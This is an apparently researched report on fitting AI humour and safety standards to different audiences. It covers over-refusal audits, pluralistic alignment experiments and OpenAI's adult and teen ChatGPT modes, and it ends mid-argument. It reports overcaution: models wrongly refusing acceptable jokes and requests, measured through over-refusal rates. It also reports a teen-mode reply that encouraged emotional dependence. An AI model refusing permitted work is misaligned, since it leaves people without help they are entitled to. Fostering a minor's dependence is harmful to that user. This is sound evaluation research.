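The filter also counted a broad range of jokes as harmful. It labelled as racist a joke in which an American tourist in London boasts that a building would be ten times taller in America, and the guide agrees, because the building is a psychiatric clinic. A filter this strict would remove many of the jokes stand-ups tell about their own people, and an average funniness score wouldn't reveal the loss.

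### Who decided what was harmful

The audits used very different judges, and none of them asked a comedy club's regulars or a school's parents.

| Audit | Who or what judged harm |
|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues (2019) | Crowdworkers, mostly without information about dialect |
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers, who wrote the requests as benign or malicious; GPT-4o judged only whether a model had refused |
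| Khorramrouz and Levy | An existing dataset's labels, with the researchers selecting suitable requests |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Existing benchmarks for the requests, and two language models for the replies |
| Dogra and colleagues | Trained classifiers and language models |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-5.1 in the rewriting test |
| Vikhorev and colleagues | Software for the filtering, volunteers for the results |
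| *Harm or Humor* | Seven volunteers, by majority vote |

The choice of judge can change the result considerably. In Dogra and colleagues' study, a classifier rated 71% of the models' ordinary jokes as toxic, while a language model rated only 35% of them that way. The language model that judged the satire rated about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic, which suggests that its ratings reflected grim subjects rather than cruel jokes. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges largely agreed about over-refusals but often disagreed about harmful replies.

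Human judges also need a definition of a harmful joke. One wording in *Harm or Humor* requires the joke to demean or target someone, but the paper's looser guideline includes sexual, violent or religious themes that could cause discomfort. Its examples of harmful jokes include a pun about a student who takes Viagra because a professor told him to study hard. The school would probably agree with that label, but a club crowd would find the joke mild.

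### Why one threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a model gives every request a risk score and refuses those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more acceptable ones. As long as the scores of acceptable and harmful requests overlap, moving the threshold can't reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers.

A better model can reduce both by separating the two kinds of request more accurately. Youden's *J* measures this:

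*J = share of harmful requests refused − share of acceptable requests refused*

*J* is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no safe ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. On the Arabic text jokes in *Harm or Humor*, ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, caught about 94% of the harmful jokes, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 76% of the safe ones. GPT-5.2 caught 77% and flagged about 12%. Ranking the two models only by harmful jokes caught would put ALLaM first, even though its *J* is about 0.18 and GPT-5.2's is about 0.66.

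Audits on other subjects fit this account. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Grok 4.20 had a higher *J* than Claude Opus 4.7, although Grok refused about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused most of all and had a *J* near zero. In *PowerBench* (2026), average refusal rates for 24 models ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. Models that refused more of one type of request also refused more of every other type, as one would expect if each model had a general level of caution.

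The trade-off is easy to miss when comparing unrelated models, because they differ in skill as well as caution. Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between over-refusal and harmful replies across their 21 models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found none across 72 models either, but within a family of generally safe models, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test about national security and public safety, no model kept both its harmful-compliance score below 15% and its over-refusal below 2%.

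### When knowing the audience could reduce both errors

Even a very capable model can't tell from a joke alone whether it is harmful if the answer depends on the audience. Suppose 100 users request the same joke, 70 for a club that would enjoy it and 30 for a school where it would hurt someone. If the model can't tell which audience a request is for and refuses half the requests at random, it will on average wrongly refuse 35 and produce 15 harmful jokes. If it identifies the audience correctly 90% of the time, those averages fall to 7 and 3.

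Setting a separate standard for each audience works only if the two audiences differ over the joke and the model can predict how each will react. The audience label also has to be accurate, and users have a reason to lie if a false label gets them jokes the model would otherwise refuse. If every pupil claims to be writing for a club, the number of harmful jokes rises from 3 to 30, while the stand-ups still get 7 wrongful refusals.

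Existing evidence shows that information about the speaker changes decisions, but not that it improves them. Crowdworkers flagged fewer tweets when they knew the dialect, and chatbots refused fewer jokes when the speaker belonged to the group being joked about. Both may just have become more lenient. A proper test would have real audiences at a club and a school judge the same jokes, then count how often a model refuses acceptable jokes and produces harmful ones, with and without a description of the audience. It would also need judgments from members of the joked-about group who belong to neither audience.

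## Experiments in fitting a model to a group's norms

Even when a model has information about its audience, it still has to apply the right standard. Researchers have tried three ways to help it do this: putting information about the group in the prompt, training the model (or the reward function that scores its replies) on the group's feedback, and combining several specialised models. Most of these experiments use opinions, values or online discussions instead of jokes, so they only indirectly test whether developers can fit a model's humour and tone to a group.

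### Did the model move towards the group?

A model may change its answers after a prompt names a group without becoming any more like that group. Wu and Bodhwani's survey from October 2026 gives a test that separates the two. Wu and Bodhwani measure how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, before and after the model receives information about the group:

*gain = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(fitted answers, group's answers)*

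*D* is a measure of distance, and a positive gain means that the model moved closer to the group. One common choice for *D* is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between two sets of probabilities and halves the result:

*TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|*

It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

The test needs each group's own answers, as the survey shows with an example of a model that swaps two groups' probabilities of choosing option A, 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. Suppose that the model chose A half the time for both groups before it received any information about them. Its distance from each group was then 0.3, so the gain is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The information made the model less accurate for both groups, which the distance for the whole population would not show.

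The gain can also be positive when the model has learned a caricature of the group. Suppose half of a comedy club's regulars would accept a harsh joke, but the model estimates 10% by default and 85% when told that the audience is a rowdy comedy club. The distance falls from 0.40 to 0.35, a gain of 0.05, but the model now badly overestimates the regulars' tolerance instead of badly underestimating it. Anyone reporting a gain should therefore also report the remaining distance and its direction.

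Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that relies on stereotypes tends to overstate the difference. They also suggest rewording the group's description to check whether the result holds. They warn that a small distance can hide a missing answer. If 70%, 20% and 10% of a group give three different answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1. The model has still missed an answer that could matter to a comedian, such as "that joke hurt me".

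### Putting the group in the prompt

The easiest method leaves the model unchanged. A developer collects material about the group, such as written rules, a description, sample conversations or past ratings, and places it before the user's request as context for the model's answer. The comedy app could include twenty jokes with the regulars' scores, and the developer could replace them next month without retraining the model.

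The largest test of this method is *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), which contains 12,149 items built from 6,919 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. In the main task, a model received a profile of a forum, a post and about four comments, and had to pick the comment the forum preferred. Votes on Reddit determined the right answer. Of the 17 models tested, DeepSeek-V3 did best with 40%, followed by GPT-4o with 39%. Guessing would score about 25%. The newest of the 17 came out in 2025, so current models may do better.

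Predicting how the votes were spread was harder still. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real spread on average, but it identified the most popular comment less than 10% of the time. A model that gives every comment roughly the same share of the votes could produce this pattern, since an even split is never very far from the real one. A developer who chose a model by average distance alone would have picked the one that was worst at identifying the most popular comment.

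Models did far better at recognising a community than at predicting its preferences. GPT-4o picked the right forum from a list of candidates 84% of the time. It kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the voting data and left only the text, so it was mostly recognising topics and vocabulary. A model may similarly identify a script as coming from a London comedy club but predict poorly which lines the audience there liked.

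The type of material in the prompt also mattered. Lin and Wei compared basic facts about a forum, a written summary of its character and its raw conversations. Models did better with the summary than with the basic facts, and best with the conversations. This fits the idea that much of a group's taste is implicit.

One of the benchmark's tasks does concern tone. Models wrote replies in a forum's style, and three other language models compared the replies in pairs. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but the ranking doesn't show whether even its replies would sound right to the forum's users.

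More material isn't always better if most of it is irrelevant to the request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, studied this with individuals. They selected 152 people with very different priorities from 959 Americans who had completed a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance, achievement and security. They also created 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict.

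For each scenario, a language model rated every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied this rating by the importance the person gave the value, relative to that person's own average:

*score = importance to the person × relevance to the request*

They put the two highest-scoring values in the prompt, along with up to two relevant values that mattered little to the person. They then measured how well the order of values in the model's advice matched the person's own order, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match.

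| Information given to the model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| Only the values selected for the request | 0.37 |
| Selected values, plus training on those values | 0.52 |

Demographic information added almost nothing, as the studies of raters would suggest. Selecting the relevant values worked better than listing all of them. This suggests that when a user asks for a joke about a grandmother, a comedy app should give the model the club's reactions to jokes about families but not the club's views on political satire.

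Human readers noticed a much smaller change than these correlations suggest. Another language model had rated which values each reply expressed. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to do the same, ratings for the selected values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, while ratings for other values stayed the same. This check covered only the prompting method, so nobody knows how large a change human readers would have noticed from the additional training.

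The method was also least effective at fitting advice to people who put power, status or achievement first. The researchers suspect that these priorities conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If they are right, a model may be easier to fit to gentle humour than to aggressive humour, although they didn't test this.

### Why a chatbot may ignore the examples

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may make this kind of prompting less effective. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with the chatbots their developers had made from them. The models had to predict answers that vary from person to person, given earlier answers from the same person or source. The chatbot was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. The researchers tried three prompt formats for each chatbot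 and used the best one, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain the difference. The chatbots usually matched or beat the pretrained models on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability.

Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the problem. In one task, models predicted how a particular person had answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The chatbot version of Google's Gemma 3 chose the right answer 40% of the time, compared with 42% for the pretrained version. But it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 2%, compared with 22% for the pretrained version (these are geometric means, calculated from the models' average loss). If a chatbot is nearly certain that a joke is unacceptable, adding a few ratings from people who liked it to the prompt won't change its judgement.

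Sorensen and colleagues tried to fix this with a different kind of training, using more than 90 tasks collected from over 40 sources. For each task, the model reads a description followed by many examples in random order, and learns to predict each output from the description and the earlier examples. In a fifth of cases they leave out the description, so the model has to rely on the examples. Since many outputs are possible, the model does best by spreading probability widely at first and narrowing it as it sees more examples.

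On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, spectrum-tuned models gave better probabilities than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 comparisons, but chose the right answer more often in only three. Spectrum tuning therefore mostly restored flexibility that chatbot training had reduced, and it added little skill at working out what a particular person or group prefers.

### Training on what a community likes

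Instead of supplying a group's preferences with every request, a developer can train them into the model. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, did this with 187 subreddits on finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. The method has four steps:

1. Collect questions that people posted in each forum, along with pairs of comments that answered them.
2. Label one comment as preferred if it got at least twice as many upvotes as the other despite appearing later. (Early comments have more time to collect votes.)
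3. Put the forum's name in front of each question and train the model to write the preferred comments.
4. Continue training on the pairs, so that the model becomes more likely to write the preferred comment and less likely to write the other one.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Let *x* be the question, *r* the forum's name and *y* a comment. The model's current probability of writing the comment is *p*, and *p₀* is its probability at the end of step 3. The score of a comment is

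*s(y) = log [p(y | r, x) ÷ p₀(y | r, x)]*

and training reduces the loss

*loss = −log σ(β × [s(preferred) − s(rejected)])*

Here *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At first both scores are 0, so *σ* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Once *β* times the difference between the scores reaches 2, the loss is about 0.13. Because *r* is part of the input, the model can learn to prefer one comment in a conservative forum and the opposite comment in a liberal one. Ordinary DPO, which leaves *r* out of the input, would average these conflicting preferences.

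Kumar and colleagues compared the community-trained model with one trained the same way but without the forum names. GPT-4 judged which answer would get more upvotes in the forum, and chose the community-trained model's answer 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. When they gave the community-trained model the name of a random forum from the same subject area, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with those written for the right forum. This is evidence that the model had learned something about particular communities and wasn't just writing better comments in general.

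In most subjects, step 3 achieved almost nothing on its own. Models that had only learned to write popular comments were chosen about equally often with and without the forum's name. They also needed to learn from the rejected comments. For a comedy app, this suggests keeping the jokes that failed as well as those that worked.

Human raters also preferred the community-trained model, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. They judged answers to 239 questions from eight forums and, like GPT-4, predicted which answer would get more upvotes. Only 58% of them used the forum in question even occasionally, and the others spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. Agreement among the raters was modest. 14% of the community-trained model's answers were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one of their three raters, compared with 19% of the other model's. Both models were built on a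 small Llama 2 model from 2023, so newer models should write better, but the experiment still can't show that a forum's own members would recognise the answers as theirs.

The upvotes also don't show disagreement within each forum. A comment with 500 upvotes may have annoyed a hundred people, and Reddit doesn't reveal how individuals voted. Kumar and colleagues warn that fitting a model to the majority may alienate members who think differently.

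### Learning a new group from a few answers

A comedy club can't supply a million pairs of comments. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, designed a method for groups with little data. They leave the language model alone and train a small additional model to predict what a group prefers. It practises on many groups, so that it can later adapt to a new one from a few examples:

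1. Choose a group at random from those with known survey answers.
2. Show the small model *m* of the group's preferences, and hide the rest.
3. Ask it to predict the hidden preferences, and adjust it so that the right ones become more probable.
4. Repeat with other groups and other values of *m*.

In symbols, training maximises the average of

*Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁ … xₙ, y₁ … yₘ)*, summed from *i = m + 1* to *n*

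where *xᵢ* is a numerical representation of a question with one possible answer, and *yᵢ* is the share of the group that chose this answer. The small model never receives the group's name. It infers what the group is like from the preferences it has been shown, so it can be used for a group that nobody has a label for, such as the Thursday crowd at one club.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, using survey questions and groups that the small model hadn't been trained on. Its predictions were closer to the groups' real answers than those of the next-best method, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. It also took much less computing to train than its closest rival. Putting the same examples in the language model's prompt made its predictions worse than those of the unmodified model with no information about the group.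 The language models in this comparison date from 2023, and newer models may use such examples better.

The method needs only 15 to 20 examples from a new group, but each example summarises many people's answers. So a club would still have to ask a fair number of regulars about each joke. It would also need comparable ratings from other clubs to train the small model.

The method also only predicts preferences and doesn't write anything. To use it in a comedy app, a developer could have the language model draft twenty jokes and the small model choose those the club is most likely to enjoy. If all twenty drafts are bland, the club will still get bland jokes. Zhao and colleagues mention this kind of use but tested the method only on multiple-choice surveys.

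### Raters can't choose what nobody offers them

The same problem can occur earlier, when a developer collects the feedback. If raters compare replies that are all alike, they can't express a preference for anything else.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies were written to express contrasting values. For someone who is grieving, for example, one might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. People's choices varied widely within each country. Yet when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their replies fitted only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

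Sampling more replies from the same model didn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies contained at least one with traditional values. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably increase this variety. Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four replies at once and to make them "represent diverse values". The share rose to 60%, even though they hadn't mentioned tradition in the instruction.

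The difference also affected training. The researchers tried several standard methods, including DPO, and none could teach a model to favour traditional values from the usual sets of replies. All of them did better with the more varied sets. Varied sets from one model were more useful than ordinary replies from 21 models. The researchers then used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

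The experiment concerns broad values, but its lesson also applies directly to humour. If the developer of the comedy app shows the regulars four puns and asks which is best, the developer will learn which puns they like, but not that they would rather hear something crueller or something about the landlord. The developer also needs to show them jokes that the default model wouldn't normally write, including some they will dislike.

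### Small decisions about feedback

A developer who has suitable replies to rate must still decide what kind of rating to collect and what to do when raters disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter. They showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany five replies each to prompts about gender. Participants rated every reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety training, so that raters would see a wide range of behaviour.

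The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies. The table shows the average change in toxicity from each model's level before this training.

| Version of the training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| **Rating scale** | |
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
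| **Handling of disagreement** | |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |
| **Training method, for toxicity and emotional awareness together** | |
| DPO | −0.159 |
| GRPO | −0.020 |

(GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average. The "group" here is a group of replies.)

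Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and developers should preserve it. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so keeping only the unanimous ones discarded most of the material. The two-point scale also lost every neutral rating. The result for averaging is better evidence for their conclusion, because averaging leaves only one label per reply, as a majority vote does, and still worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

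The results also depended on whose ratings the models were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on white raters' ratings compared with Black raters'. These gaps are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. A developer could therefore recruit the right audience and still lose much of the benefit because of how it combines their ratings.

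The study doesn't show that any group got the model it wanted, because the women, men, liberals and conservatives who supplied the ratings never judged the results. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard instead. Not every group wants lower toxicity, either. A school would welcome it, but the version with the largest reduction might be the worst one for a comedy club.

### Combining specialised models

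A developer may want to use a powerful commercial model that it can't retrain. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, put smaller models around it, each trained on one community's writing. To follow a particular group, the system works like this:

1. Each community model reads the request and writes a comment.
2. The main model chooses the comment that best reflects the group the user has named.
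3. The main model writes the final reply, using that comment as a guide.

The same system can summarise all the comments, which gives a range of views, or estimate how a whole population would answer. For an estimate, the main model works out the probability of each answer after reading each comment, and the system adds these up according to the size of the communities:

*d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ*

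The weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose that 70% of a crowd are regulars and 30% are tourists, and that a joke would please 80% of the regulars and 20% of the tourists. The system should estimate that the joke will please 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the crowd.

Feng and colleagues trained six community models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing material from American news outlets and social media. They then asked a system combining these with a main model for the most common survey answer in various American groups. With ChatGPT as the main model, the system was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. With Llama 2 13B, its accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative method. The gains were largest for political parties, which the community models' training material represented best.

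The main advantage is that developers can add a community later. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures, the system's estimates for Japan and India moved 5.2% closer to real survey answers. Adding an African model improved the estimates for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The estimates for other countries stayed about as accurate as before.

The main model still writes the final reply, so it can reintroduce its default standard. When the main models summarised all the comments, only about half of the comments could be traced in the reply, and about a third of its sentences came from none of them. In the comedy app, a club model might suggest a sharp line about the grandmother's cooking and the main model might soften it. The experiments with political opinions don't show how often that would happen with jokes.

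Choosing the component models also gives the developer a good deal of power. Wu and Bodhwani note that no weighting can represent a community that has no model. If every model counts equally, splitting one viewpoint between two models doubles its influence. A hateful community could also supply a model as easily as any other. Feng and colleagues say that deployers should exclude models built for malicious purposes, but they didn't test a way to detect them. Zhao and colleagues give similar warnings about their own method, as do Kumar and colleagues about theirs. All three teams thus leave open whether a model fitted to one group would still meet minimum standards shared by all groups.

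### Small groups and changing tastes

A fitted standard might help small groups most, but they are also the hardest to fit. In *CommunityBench*, models predicted the preferences of popular forums much better than those of forums with few subscribers. Kumar and colleagues got mixed results from human raters for history forums and suggest that the data may have been too limited, although they had more than 28,000 pairs of comments for those forums. By comparison, a comedy club would have only 3,000 ratings if thirty regulars each rated a hundred jokes.

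Sparse data also makes success harder to measure. Suppose that 15 out of 25 regulars, or 60%, say a joke is fine. The standard error is

*√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.10*

so the true share among all the regulars could easily be anywhere between 40% and 80%. A fitted model that seems to have moved 0.05 closer to the club may not have moved closer at all. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting small groups borrow information from similar ones, which steadies the estimates but assumes that the groups really are similar. A club with an unusual sense of humour would lose some of what makes it unusual.

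Taste also changes after training ends. The Reddit archive that Kumar and colleagues used stops in April 2023, and they drew their test questions at random from the same archive, so their results show only how well the model fitted the forums of that period. A fairer test of a deployed product would train on one year's reactions and test on the next year's. Wu and Bodhwani treat predictions for later periods as a separate ability that needs its own test. Prompts are easier to update than trained models, because a developer can quickly replace last year's ratings without retraining, but someone still has to keep collecting new ratings from the group's regular members.

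### Hardly any of this involved jokes

None of these experiments had a comedy audience judge jokes from a model fitted to that audience. The closest measures are the style task in *CommunityBench*, which other language models judged, and Kumar and colleagues' observation that their model's tone suited the forums better in selected examples. Kumar and colleagues also removed posts marked as adult content, which would exclude much of what people say in comedy clubs. Vikhorev and colleagues had earlier trained a model on jokes that had passed a general filter for offensive content, but without a particular audience in mind.

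Opinions are probably easier to fit than humour. Survey questions come with a fixed list of answers, and a model that captures a group's politics can often predict the group's answer to a new question. A joke can fail because of one word, and a club that liked one joke about landlords may not like the next. Zhao and colleagues name creative preferences as a harder case for future work, because people may differ much more over them.

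## What happened when products set different standards for different users

Companies already apply different standards to different users, mostly according to the user's age or the product they are using. Unlike the fitting experiments, these products reach real audiences, but the evidence from them is messier. An announcement shows only what the company intends to do, and outsiders can usually test a product only through ordinary accounts.

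In the main case, OpenAI divided ChatGPT users by age. It planned a looser version for adults and a stricter one for teenagers, but has launched only the stricter one.

### The adult version

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age. He defended the plan by writing that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy, which would give adults leeway and take precautions for younger users, to R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The investor Mark Cuban said he didn't see how OpenAI could keep children out.

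Altman applied the argument against a single default to age, where it is probably easiest to make because cinemas and shops already treat adults and children differently.

The feature still hasn't appeared. OpenAI first planned it for December 2025 and then for early 2026. In March it postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it would carry out long-term research into how sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people before deciding. In September the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção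 de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

Most of what is known about the reasons comes from unnamed sources. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January. The advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. Some investors saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation and only a "relatively small upside".

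The technical reason matters most for audience-fitted standards. The Next Web reports that engineers struggled to get explicit material reliably out of models that earlier training had taught to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. Loosening one limit for adults seems to have loosened others that OpenAI wanted to keep for everyone. The fitting experiments did not settle whether limits shared by all audiences would survive this kind of training. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and erotica is an extreme case, but a developer who trains a model on a rowdy club's material should test for the same problem.

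### Guessing a user's age

A company that offers two versions of a product also has to decide who gets which. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, and *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* describes its purposes as protecting minors and making an adult version possible.

ChatGPT's age prediction system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. When the system isn't confident, ChatGPT applies the teen protections, which reduce graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things.

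If the system moves an adult into the teen version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

In January OpenAI promised misclassified users that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. By November its help page said that verification wasn't available for every account, and that a bug in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't use it. Adults could still verify at any time if a new prediction had moved them out of the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* also describes adults who were put in teen mode and felt that getting out of it invaded their privacy.

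Press reports in March 2026 put the error rate at around 10% or slightly higher, but they differ on what it measured. The Next Web takes it to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten, while The Decoder describes minors misclassified as adults. A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 18 and the system is wrong about 10% of each age group, it gives 10 minors the adult version and 90 adults the teen version. Half of the 180 people in the teen version are then adults. A more cautious setting would give fewer minors the adult version but more adults the teen version.

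The harm from such mistakes depends on how different the two versions are. A fifteen-year-old who gets the adult version by accident probably comes to little harm if it only allows gorier stories, but the mistake is much more serious if it writes erotica on request. This may be why OpenAI could launch age prediction but not the adult version that relied on it. A comedy product would likewise have to identify its audience more accurately the more its club setting differed from its classroom setting.

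OpenAI lets people choose a stricter standard more easily than a looser one. Adults can switch on a setting called "Reduce sensitive content", which is on by default for teenagers, who can't switch it off. Mistakenly treating a teenager as an adult is harder to correct. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a teenager whose protections are about to end gets about a week's notice and can verify that they are still under 18, but a parent can't do this for them. The correction therefore depends on teenagers acting to keep restrictions that many would be glad to lose.

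### What outsiders found in the teen version

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, it is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and features, not a separate model, and ChatGPT turns them on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to teenagers. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about technology.

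Several of the new rules concern tone. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The rules also forbid first-person violent role play, even if it isn't graphic, which could rule out a slapstick sword fight with the chatbot as one of the fighters. Teenagers can still choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out.

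The Institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it checked that its accounts had the new features, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The table compares some of OpenAI's promises with the results, including details from *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* by the Institute's Geoffrey Fowler (2026).

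| What OpenAI announced | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| No sexual role play | ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play |
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | Replies in conversations about friendship were no better than before the launch |
| Alerts to parents in limited high-risk situations | No alerts on more than a dozen new accounts; four on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations |
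| Teen version for anyone the system estimates to be under 18 | About 1,000 prompts over a week, from testers posing as teenagers on adult accounts, never triggered it |
| Study mode that guides pupils towards an answer | A "Show me the answer" button appeared 43% of the time during study hours set by parents |

ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers in crisis to talk to a trusted adult, but it less often referred them to a specific doctor or mental health professional (58%, down from 68%). Among replies that the Institute's clinical reviewers thought should include a crisis resource, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

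OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fowler accepts that the controls can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but says the testers saw failures well after that. The delay could explain some missing alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain why adult accounts stayed in the adult version after testers had repeatedly said they were 13 and ChatGPT had acknowledged it. The delay is also a weakness itself. The Family Online Safety Institute had found delayed enforcement in OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

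The drop in hotline mentions is harder to interpret. The Institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT during the same weeks. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts before and after the launch would have helped separate its effect from that of any other changes. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, although the Institute says it has full editorial independence.

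The results suggest that it is easier to enforce a ban on a type of content than to change how a chatbot talks. ChatGPT refused sexual role play, but when a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI can write a rule against encouraging dependence, but the line between a warm reply and a clingy one is mostly implicit. Comic tone would probably be as difficult to change, although the tests concentrated on safety, friendship and homework and did not measure humour.

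Age prediction also estimates the age of the person typing, who may not be the audience. Even if it works perfectly, a teacher who shows ChatGPT's jokes to a class gets the adult version, and a seventeen-year-old comedian writing for an adult club gets the teen version.

### What operators and users can change

OpenAI and Anthropic also let operators and users adjust how a model talks, within limits. This makes it practical to set different standards for two apps with different icons, because the operator's prompt specifies which app the model is in.

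Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that can be overridden, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and the company concedes in the October 2025 Model Spec that these defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". One of the three goals listed in *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which supports the suspicion that companies choose cautious defaults partly to protect themselves.

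Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar hierarchy. Operators can change Claude's defaults for a legitimate business reason, and can widen or narrow what their users may change. Users can ask for crude language or brutally blunt feedback unless an operator has prevented it. Claude should be more careful with requests to loosen its behaviour than to tighten it, much as ChatGPT asks adults for proof of age before removing teen protections. Operators can't direct Claude to demean users in ways they wouldn't want, which allows a roast app but rules out a help desk that insults its customers.

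The two companies differ more over which rules nobody can change. OpenAI bans demeaning ethnic jokes whatever the operator says. Anthropic's short list of hard constraints covers things like mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children, but not offensive jokes. Claude has to weigh such a joke's value against the harm it could do, and may still refuse to write it.

Applied to the request for a joke about the user's own ethnic group, the two texts give broadly similar results:

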